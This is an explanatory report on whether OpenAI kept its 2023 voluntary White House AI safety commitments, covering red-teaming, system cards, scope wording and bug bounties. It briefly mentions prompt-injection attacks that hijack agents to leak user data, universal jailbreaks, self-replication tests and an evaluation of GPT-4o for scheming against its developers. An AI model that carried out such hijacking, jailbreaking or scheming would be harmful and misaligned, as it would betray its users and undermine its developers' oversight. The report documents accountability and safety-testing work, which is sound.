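# One-year assessments of whether OpenAI kept its July 2023 voluntary commitments

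## What OpenAI promised and how it could be checked

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence, together with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. The commitments had no legal force, and the administration assigned nobody to check them. Journalists, academics and independent trackers checked them around the first anniversary and in the following months. They reached different verdicts on OpenAI, partly because of how the promises were worded.

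### How the deal came about

The administration was in talks with the companies by May 2023. That month President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe products, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). A second meeting, on cybersecurity, followed at the companies' request. By July the administration had brokered a set of commitments that seven companies accepted. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, Associated Press, 2023) described them as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress.

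OpenAI announced the commitments in a post titled *Moving AI Governance Forward*, which reproduces the White House text in full. In the post, Anna Makanju, the company's vice-president of global affairs, described the commitments as contributing "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new AI laws. The post gives no timetable and adds no measures to the White House text. Microsoft announced extra promises the same day, including support for a licensing regime for highly capable models.

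Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the 16th signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

### The eight commitments

Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm, so that the developer can find its faults. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders to report faults. A system card is OpenAI's published report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

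The table summarizes the July 2023 commitments as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The last column shows whether the wording limits each commitment to certain powerful models, which the text calls models or systems "in scope" or "within scope".

| No. | Commitment | Concrete duty | Confined to models in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red-teaming | Test major new releases inside the company and with outside experts, for weapons risks, cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication and bias | Yes |
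| 2 | Information sharing | Set up or join a forum for shared safety standards, and engage with governments, civil society and academia | No |
| 3 | Security of model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, run an insider-threat detection programme, keep unreleased weights in a secure environment | Yes |
| 4 | Third-party reporting of faults | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty | Yes |
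| 5 | Marking of AI-made audio and images | Attach a watermark or a record of origin, and build a tool that recognises the company's own output | Yes |
| 6 | Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new public release | Yes |
| 7 | Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, protect children | No |
| 8 | Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, help citizens understand AI | No |

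Some of the duties are easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can look up whether a company belongs to a forum, which is part of the second commitment. OpenAI met that part almost at once. Ee and O'Brien report in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that, five days after the announcement, OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. It is much harder to see what the members tell one another there. The seventh commitment is vaguer still, since companies promise only to commit "generally" to its aims.

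The fifth commitment covers sound and pictures but not text, so it doesn't require OpenAI to mark the written answers of ChatGPT, its best-known product. Ee and O'Brien noted the technical barriers to watermarking text but could not tell whether those barriers were the reason for the omission.

### The public reporting commitment

The sixth commitment is the only one whose core duty is to publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that a company could therefore keep the other promises without leaving public evidence of having done so. However, the first commitment also requires companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the reports required by the sixth, so a thin report weakens the public evidence on both commitments.

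The sixth commitment is headed by a promise to report a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The text below the heading lists four things that each report should contain. *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), on OpenAI's website, is an example of such a report. It covers GPT-4o, a model for text, images and sound that OpenAI launched in May 2024.

The report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, but it also lets the company decide what to withhold. The commitment covers only evaluations that took place, so a company that tested little would have little to report. For GPT-4o, OpenAI published ratings under its Preparedness Framework,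 a policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. It rated the model low in three of the four risk categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion.

OpenAI promised to report *significant limitations*, meaning weaknesses in performance that affect where people should use the model. A list of known faults would not be enough unless readers could also tell which uses to avoid. For example, the GPT-4o card warns that moderation of the voice feature may lead to too many refusals in non-English conversations.

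*Societal risks.* The report should discuss the model's effects on risks such as fairness and bias. Because the commitment requires only "discussion", a few paragraphs without any measurement would arguably satisfy it. OpenAI did test GPT-4o on 27 English voice samples from speakers of many countries, and found the results marginally, but not significantly, worse than with OpenAI's standard voices.

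*Results of adversarial testing.* This item is stricter because it requires results, not just a statement that red-teaming took place. It covers the tests the company ran to judge whether the model was fit for release. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o in four phases. It also disclosed that, on rare occasions during testing, the model began to imitate the user's voice.

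### Which models the commitments cover

Under the July 2023 text, promises about particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The frontier models it names are OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. All models already on the market were therefore exempt. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that a new system only as capable as GPT-4, then the best general-purpose system, would also be exempt.

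The September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers models more powerful than the best one the company itself has produced.

Suppose Google had followed PaLM 2 with a model that beat PaLM 2 but fell short of GPT-4. The new model would be in scope under the September test but not the July test, so only the September test would require Google to red-team it and report on it.

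The two tests initially covered the same OpenAI models, because the company's own best model was the industry frontier. They differ once a competitor takes the lead. An OpenAI model that improved on its predecessor but trailed the competitor would be in scope under the September wording. Under the July wording, it would be out of scope if "current" refers to the day of each release, but in scope if "current" refers to July 2023 and the model is stronger than GPT-4. It is also uncertain which text binds OpenAI. The company's own announcement uses the July wording, and the September announcement covers only the eight new companies' commitments.

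The word "overall" is also ambiguous. By OpenAI's account, GPT-4o matched the earlier GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code and did better in other languages, vision and audio. A company could argue that such a model was not more powerful overall. OpenAI, however, described its publication of the GPT-4o system card as consistent with the White House commitments, and a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had tested the model extensively in order to comply with them. It is therefore fair to hold GPT-4o to the full text. Both wordings appear to exclude smaller and cheaper versions of existing models.

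### What the text left out

Neither version contains a deadline, a standard of sufficiency, a monitor or a penalty.

The White House said that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but none of the commitments has a deadline. This matters most for public reporting, because it is unclear how soon after a release the report must appear. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published the system card on 8 August. The wording is too vague to establish whether a gap of nearly three months breaks the promise.

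The lack of a standard is probably the most fundamental of the four problems, because it would have hampered even an official auditor. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bug bounty "that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". Ee and O'Brien found a similar gap in the first commitment, which does not say how the results of red-teaming should affect the decision to release a model. On a literal reading, a company could discover a serious fault, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. Two researchers on Wang and colleagues' team scored the signatories separately and disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. The team named the ambiguity of the commitments as a core reason.

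O'Brien and Miller observed on the first day that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Fist asked for a way for companies to prove that they had done enough, but the administration did not create one. Fist wanted this especially for security, where a measure on paper can differ greatly from one that works.

The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might still act against a company that broke its public commitments.

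The White House meant the commitments to be temporary. The preamble calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them in effect until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The clause does not specify which country's regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. The change of president did not formally end the commitments. Wang and colleagues note that the Biden administration's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but the commitments were not undone. When FedScoop asked the signatories about the commitments after the November 2024 election, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, OpenAI answered that it was committed to working with the Trump administration, but its reported reply did not say whether it would keep the promises.

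### The assessments

There was no official audit, so the evidence on OpenAI's conduct comes mainly from the assessments below. Some of them appeared well after the first anniversary.

- 12 July 2024: The Washington Post, in a report that the Sun Journal reprinted, examined how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before its launch, relying largely on people with inside knowledge.
- July 2024, for the anniversary: MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Six replied, OpenAI among them, and outside researchers commented.
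- Around the same time: Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reviewed the companies' compliance with the help of Stein-Perlman's findings for his project AI Lab Watch, which also keeps AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* page, a running record of what companies have promised.
- After the November 2024 election: FedScoop, a news site on government technology, asked all 16 signatories whether they still stood by the commitments.
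- 11 August 2025: Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions drawn from the wording of the commitments. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

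## Assessments based on what OpenAI said and published

Journalists at two outlets asked OpenAI how it had kept the commitments, and a team of academics scored the documents it had published. All three assessments therefore rely on the company's own account of its conduct. Only the academics gave OpenAI an individual score, which was the highest of any signatory, although public reporting was one of its weaker areas.

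### The anniversary survey

Melissa Heikkilä's article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* appeared in MIT Technology Review on 22 July 2024. Every original signatory except Inflection answered her questions. The outside experts who reviewed the replies included Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University.

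The article ends its discussion of each of the eight commitments with a grade for the companies as a group, not for OpenAI alone. The table lists these grades beside the work that Heikkilä credited to OpenAI.

| Commitment | Grade for the companies together | Work credited to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Good | A preparedness team that tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; tests with outside experts before launch |
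| Information sharing | More work is needed | Co-founding the Frontier Model Forum; a representative on a United Nations advisory body on AI |
| Security of model weights | Good | Six security measures set out in May 2024; grants for research on cyber defence |
| Third-party reporting of faults | More work is needed | A bug bounty |
| Marking of AI-made audio and images | Good | Watermarks in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model; a tool that recognises images made by DALL-E 3 |
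| Public reporting | More work is needed | No OpenAI document named |
| Research on societal risks | Very good | Training models to refuse hateful or extremist requests |
| Society's greatest challenges | Very good | Research partnerships; credits for a clean-energy hackathon |

Much of this evidence shows that OpenAI did work related to a commitment, not that it kept the commitment. On weight security, for example, the six measures were largely proposals for protecting future systems, and the grants pay outsiders to develop cyber defences. Neither shows that OpenAI limited access to its weights or watched for insider threats, as it had promised.

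The gap under public reporting is odd, because OpenAI had published two system cards since making the commitments, one for DALL-E 3 and one for GPT-4's ability to interpret images. It listed both in an October 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit (OpenAI, 2023). But GPT-4o still had no system card when the article appeared, and a collective grade doesn't show whether that delay counted against the companies.

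Hickok's overall view was harsher than most of the grades. Hickok saw some good practices in how the companies treated their own products, but said the companies were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on good governance and protecting rights.

In November 2024 MLex, a regulatory news service, again collected the companies' own accounts. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) obtained details from every original signatory except Inflection, whose chief executive sent a general statement. OpenAI again described its preparedness team and said it tested new models before launch with experts at the UK and US governments' AI Safety Institutes. Miller did not grade the companies but noted that none of their updates used the word "audit". (OpenAI's 2023 update does mention outside audits, but of its general security programme.) Miller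 also quoted Ben Buchanan, the Biden administration's special adviser on AI, as saying the companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a report on testing and performance with each major new system. That was too generous to OpenAI, whose report on GPT-4o was delayed.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

Wang and colleagues searched the companies' publications instead of asking them questions. They turned the commitments into 30 indicators. The promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, for example, became four of them. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found public documents from the company that showed it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise.

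The researchers began with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, model cards, usage policies and blog posts. They then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit each indicator, and reviewed the documents it linked to. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly for fairness, so that every company could control its own score by deciding what to publish.

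The starting date let companies earn points for things they were already doing before July 2023. Both of OpenAI's points for third-party reporting are based on its April 2023 announcement of a bug bounty, three months before the commitments. Critics also dispute whether the programme covers the right kind of fault.

The two researchers who did the initial scoring recorded a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations of company and indicator (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team calls that rate substantial agreement, but two people who each gave points at random to about half the combinations would agree about half the time. The actual rate is roughly midway between that and perfect agreement, so a fair number of the final scores were judgement calls.

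For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model on 31 December 2024. For OpenAI they chose o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, whose system card came out that month. This choice helped OpenAI because the commitment calls for a report on every significant new release, but OpenAI could earn the points with a thorough report on o1 even if its reports on other models were late or thin. The researchers acknowledge that other models may also be in scope.

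### OpenAI's score by commitment

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score of the 16 signatories, 25 of 30 points (83.3%). Anthropic came second with 24 points, so a different decision on one indicator could have produced a tie. The mean score was 53.3%, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3%.

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% | 35% |
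| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 100% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of faults | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% |
| Marking of AI-made audio and images | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% |
| Total | 25 of 30 | 83.3% | 53.3% |

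The total gives more weight to commitments with more indicators. Public reporting supplies seven of the 30 points and third-party reporting only two, although the White House text does not rank one above the other. If each commitment counts equally, OpenAI's score is the average of its eight percentages:

(100 + 100 + 66.7 + 100 + 100 + 71.4 + 75 + 66.7) ÷ 8 ≈ 85%

The change is small, but it widens OpenAI's lead, because Anthropic falls to 77% on the same basis.

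OpenAI ranked first because of its scores for testing and information sharing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming that covered every risk named in the commitment. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing information with government, which they received for agreements that give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. OpenAI announced its agreement on 29 August 2024, after Heikkilä's article, so the two assessments may differ partly because of real changes in the months between them.

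OpenAI scored five of the seven points for public reporting, the same as Cohere, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic scored all seven, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia scored six each.

### The five missing points

OpenAI scored zero on detecting insider threats, reporting limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand AI. The evidence for these scores varies a good deal.

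The researchers found no evidence that OpenAI had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored it zero on this point. OpenAI had written in its October 2023 update that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights, but it did not describe a programme. In 2024 it advertised for an insider risk investigator "as a part of our commitment to the White House". The duties included detecting and analysing possible insider threats, though a vacancy doesn't prove that a programme was running. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* later relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI had dismissed members of its insider risk team. OpenAI confirmed the changes to The Information. The company therefore had such a team at some point, and the zero probably reflects how little it had published about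 the team's work. Anthropic earned this point because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk programme.

The zero for limitations is the most debatable. The researchers gave it because the o1 system card describes a number of safety challenges but gives no "comprehensive description" of the model's limitations. Their written criterion requires limitations specific to the company's model rather than common to AI in general, but it does not require a comprehensive description. Stability AI earned the same point for a model card that, in the researchers' words, "describes some limitations", so OpenAI may have faced a stricter test than some of its competitors.

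In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), OpenAI claims to meet this part of the commitment, stating that its system cards inform readers about "limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use". The quoted phrase is almost identical to the White House wording, and the update gives no example from any card.

*Appropriate uses.* The case against OpenAI is stronger here. Its usage policies list what people may not do with its models, which earned it the point for inappropriate uses, but the researchers found no account of what the models are suitable for. Twelve of the 16 companies earned the point for appropriate uses. Amazon, for example, publishes intended uses for its Nova models in short documents called service cards. OpenAI could have earned the point with a page of text, at no obvious risk to security.

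*Trust and safety teams.* To earn this point, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that it had enough resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. The researchers noted OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees major releases, but found no mention of a trust and safety team. This is partly because OpenAI uses a different name. In its February 2025 update, published after the cut-off date, OpenAI described "platform safety teams" that write its usage policies, monitor how people use its models and act against violations, but it did not give the teams' size or budget.

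No company earned the point for public understanding. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the researchers withheld the point because the fund's description covered AI's capabilities and not its nature, limitations and impact, which the commitment also mentions. The highest score they gave any signatory on the other indicators was 25 out of 29.

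### How much a point is worth

A point means that OpenAI published evidence of some relevant action, not that the action was good or sufficient. The White House had not set a standard, so Wang and colleagues chose what they considered the "minimum viable standard for public accountability". They credited helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

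Some of OpenAI's points look generous. The researchers gave it credit for marking AI-made audio, but their criterion refers to audio from publicly available models. In the February 2025 update, OpenAI mentions audio watermarks only in Voice Engine, which was then still a research preview. The researchers also gave it the point for reporting on societal risks because the o1 card covers weapons risks and effects on occupations, although the commitment's examples are fairness and bias. OpenAI earned another point for working with the company Color Health to speed up cancer patients' access to treatment. Amazon missed that point because the researchers judged its work with drug developers and energy users to be commercial.

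If OpenAI lost all three points in these cases, it would have 22, or 73%, still well above the average. But it would fall behind Anthropic and Google, unless they also lost points when rechecked. The score is better evidence that OpenAI was among the more forthcoming signatories than that it was the most forthcoming.

None of the indicators covers when a safety report is published, although a report is most useful before people start relying on the model. According to its 2023 update, OpenAI published the cards for DALL-E 3 and for GPT-4's image abilities before it made either available in ChatGPT. It did not do so with GPT-4o. In February 2025 it promised to publish a card for deep research, a tool that carries out research tasks on the web, before it would "expand access", so some users already had the tool. OpenAI had become less consistent about publishing cards before release, but this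 would not have changed its score.

The scores of zero need similar care, because a company could keep most of the commitments without publishing any evidence of it. For weight security, there is even a good reason to say little, since details could help a thief. But the commitment on limitations and appropriate uses requires publication, so if the researchers searched well and read the o1 card fairly, OpenAI breached it by not publishing that information.

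The magazine's grades and the academic scores are not independent. Bommasani reviewed the companies' replies for Heikkilä and is one of four co-authors on the academic study, which lists Heikkilä in its acknowledgements. Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with Heikkilä's, but their scores for the six companies that answered the magazine agree only in part. Together, those companies earned 83% of the available points for information sharing and 81% for public reporting, two areas where the magazine wanted more work. They earned only 44% for weight security, which the magazine graded "good", and 50% for society's greatest challenges, which it graded "very good".

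Some of this difference arose because OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-4o and o1 in the five months between the article and the cut-off date. Most of it probably comes from the assessors asking different questions. Heikkilä judged whether the companies had done enough, so model cards could be common but still inadequate. Wang and colleagues checked whether evidence existed for each item on a list, so a thin report could score as well as a detailed one.

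## Assessments based on insiders, trackers and outside tests

The magazine and the academic team relied on what OpenAI said about itself. Other assessors spoke to people inside the company, compared its conduct with its written promises, or tried out its products and reporting channels. They were more critical, above all of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and how long it took to publish the results.

### The hurried tests of GPT-4o

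OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. On 12 July the Washington Post reported, in the article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. Its sources were three unnamed people familiar with the weeks before the launch. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before this testing began, and the testers completed it in a single week despite complaints from employees. One of the three sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

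Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said that OpenAI had tested extensively, both internally and externally, to comply with the White House commitments, and had at first held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Held added that the company would allow more time for the process in future.

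A representative of the preparedness team, whom the Post did not name, confirmed that the tests took a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said that a week was enough to complete them. The team had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team had also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even so, the representative said, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

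Both sides therefore agree about the week of testing but disagree about whether it was enough. The Post's sources complained that OpenAI treated the tests as an afterthought, but did not claim that it released a model it knew to be dangerous. Many of the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. The fallback partly addresses the complaint, since it gave OpenAI another model to release. But using it depended on somebody spotting a problem in time, and the preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results for OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

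The system card describes a longer testing programme. OpenAI gave outside red-teamers access from early March to late June, starting with 10 people and ending with 65. They looked mostly at problems such as violent content, misinformation, bias and impersonation. OpenAI says it tested for catastrophic risks throughout development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The hurried week was probably that final sweep, which would explain why the team had an earlier, tested version to fall back on.

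The results were reassuring. GPT-4o attempted 172 tasks from hacking competitions and solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed the full tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself. Two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, also tested the model, and Apollo thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. But they tested it after OpenAI had released the text version, so their work could not have influenced the decision to release it.

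The accusation that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o concerns the first commitment, on red-teaming. That commitment does not say how long tests should last, and OpenAI had both its own staff and outsiders test the model. The hurried week of testing is evidence of poor planning, but it is hard to call it a broken promise.

### The late system card

The charge of late reporting, which concerns the sixth commitment, on public reporting, is stronger. At launch, OpenAI said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium risk in any category of its Preparedness Framework. Between 24 and 26 July, it added a short "Risk Scorecard" to the model's web page, with an overall rating of medium but no ratings for individual categories. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after launch.

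In *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch objected to the scorecard about a week after it appeared. OpenAI had promised to publish a rating for each category in its framework and to report its safety evaluations under the White House commitments, but it had "still said nothing about how it evaluated 4o". He thought the delay would probably have been fine if OpenAI had admitted it was behind schedule and explained its plan. He was more frustrated that the company took credit for following the framework without acknowledging the gaps. When 4o's system card came out five days later, he welcomed it and wrote that it contained "most of what I wanted", although it gave little detail about the Preparedness tests.

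OpenAI itself treated GPT-4o as covered by the commitments, so its best defence for the delay is that they set no deadline and that much of the card concerns voice features it had held back in May. The argument about voice is weak because OpenAI based its ratings for cyber, biological and autonomy risks on tests of the model's text abilities, which people could use from the start. The July scorecard is also dated 8 May, so the company had apparently settled the overall rating five days before launch. It could have published those results in May and reported on voice later. Instead, people used the text version without the promised report until the card came out.

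### Transformer's review and EPIC's complaint

GPT-4o still had no system card when Transformer published its anniversary article. In the article, Stein-Perlman said most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. The article gives the hurried tests of GPT-4o as an example, but it relies on the Washington Post's report and adds no independent evidence about them.

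On one point OpenAI compares well with its competitors. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could replicate themselves, a risk that the first commitment names. OpenAI did run such tests on GPT-4o. (Meta answered that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.)

Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, told Transformer that the companies had "the trappings of really responsible AI development and use" without much follow-through. Fergusson said that even when a company claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers were looking for. That was true of GPT-4o in July. In August OpenAI listed the subjects its red-teamers had covered and published scores for several tests, which answered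 part of the criticism, but it still chose which results to release.

In October 2024 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) is mainly about privacy, bias and false output, including in products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. EPIC argues that OpenAI has failed to show that its products meet "established public policy standards", and relies on four of them: the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

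The July 2023 commitments are not among the complaint's four standards. Miller described the complaint as being about OpenAI's "reporting commitments" under the executive order, which makes it sound closer to the voluntary commitments than it is. The choice of standards also limits the complaint's legal force, because the commission may treat public policies as supporting evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding.

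EPIC's allegation closest to public reporting is that OpenAI had "ceased publication of any details" about the data it used to train its newer models. This is slightly overstated, since the GPT-4o card names broad types of data and one supplier, the image library Shutterstock. But EPIC was right that OpenAI disclosed little. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a centre that studies large AI models, later gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. However, the commitments do not require companies to report on training data, so OpenAI did not break them by withholding these details.

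### The bug bounty dispute

The assessors disagreed about whether OpenAI's bug bounty satisfied the fourth commitment, on third-party reporting of faults. Heikkilä counted the programme as covering AI systems, and Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks, but Stein-Perlman said the programme excluded problems with the models themselves.

OpenAI's (2023) launch terms for the programme support Stein-Perlman. The company paid for security faults, but according to the rules quoted by TechTarget, the content of "model prompts and responses" was strictly out of scope unless it had a verifiable effect on security. Someone who got ChatGPT to explain how to make a weapon would have earned nothing. OpenAI said model safety issues do not suit a bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs".

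Whether this broke the promise depends on how one reads the wording. The companies committed to reward reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or "to include AI systems in their existing ...". The mention of unsafe behaviour suggests that the White House had the models' behaviour in mind. But OpenAI already had a bounty for the software around its models, and could argue that this satisfied the second option. Stein-Perlman could therefore criticise the exclusion and still accept that such a programme arguably complied.

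OpenAI has since begun to pay people for finding some faults in its models. In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to apply to look for a universal jailbreak in ChatGPT agent, here meaning a single prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on all ten biological and chemical questions in a set. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) extended the challenge to GPT-5 that September.

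OpenAI (2026) then opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers certain harmful behaviour by AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. For example, researchers can report text that hijacks an agent and makes it leak the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks remain outside the public programme, though OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement.

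OpenAI now meets the fourth commitment much more clearly than it did in 2024, because the public can earn rewards for reporting some unsafe behaviour. It still decides who may join the search for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Outsiders also have little influence over what happens to their findings. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and do not guarantee action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, so even well-connected testers have this problem.

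### Jones's test of the reporting channels

Adam Jones ran a more basic test of whether companies could receive and respond to fault reports. In February 2024 Jones, acting in a personal capacity, reviewed the companies' procedures and sent them trial reports. OpenAI scored 12 out of 20, level with Cohere and slightly above the average of about 11. Google and Nvidia scored 20, and Microsoft scored 18. OpenAI's score was below the 17 that a company could have earned simply by listing a contact email address and responding to queries.

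Jones drew on companies' promises to both the UK government and the White House, and covered ordinary security faults as well as faults in models. The scores did not depend on whether a company paid for reports, the subject of the fourth commitment. A score of 12 therefore does not show that OpenAI broke that commitment, but it does show that full marks for having a bounty reveal little about how a company handles reports.

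### GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), an OpenAI spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card. Two days later, OpenAI (2025) did publish a card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a fuller answer for CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, citing the newly revised Preparedness Framework and the company's 2023 post on AI governance. The passage cited from the post was the scope clause of the White House commitments, which refers to the "current industry frontier", so OpenAI was still relying on the July 2023 wording nearly two years later.

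This defence works only if "current" means at the time of release, not in July 2023, because GPT-4.1 was almost certainly stronger than GPT-4. On OpenAI's reading, a company can release a widely used model without a report as long as a stronger one is already on the market. GPT-4.1 was well known, and OpenAI planned to keep it in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026, according to its *Model release notes*.

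Outside testers filled part of the gap. SplxAI, a red-teaming company, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules and gave GPT-4.1 the same instructions it had given GPT-4o. In more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the instructions came from tests of the older model. SplxAI got better results when it started again with OpenAI's guidance, though this took four to five hours. A business replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 would still have wanted to know about the problem, which is the kind of limitation the sixth commitment asks companies to report.

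Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wanted the company to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment". He meant its commitment to test fine-tuned models (existing models given extra training), not the White House commitments. Under the revised framework, OpenAI also stopped pre-release testing for persuasion, the only category in which GPT-4o had scored above low.

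By 2026 OpenAI was reporting on a wider range of models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI also published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) for an update to two existing models, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. OpenAI could probably have skipped some of these documents under the test it applied to GPT-4.1.

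OpenAI has also withheld a model on safety grounds. In September, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision went further than the commitments required.

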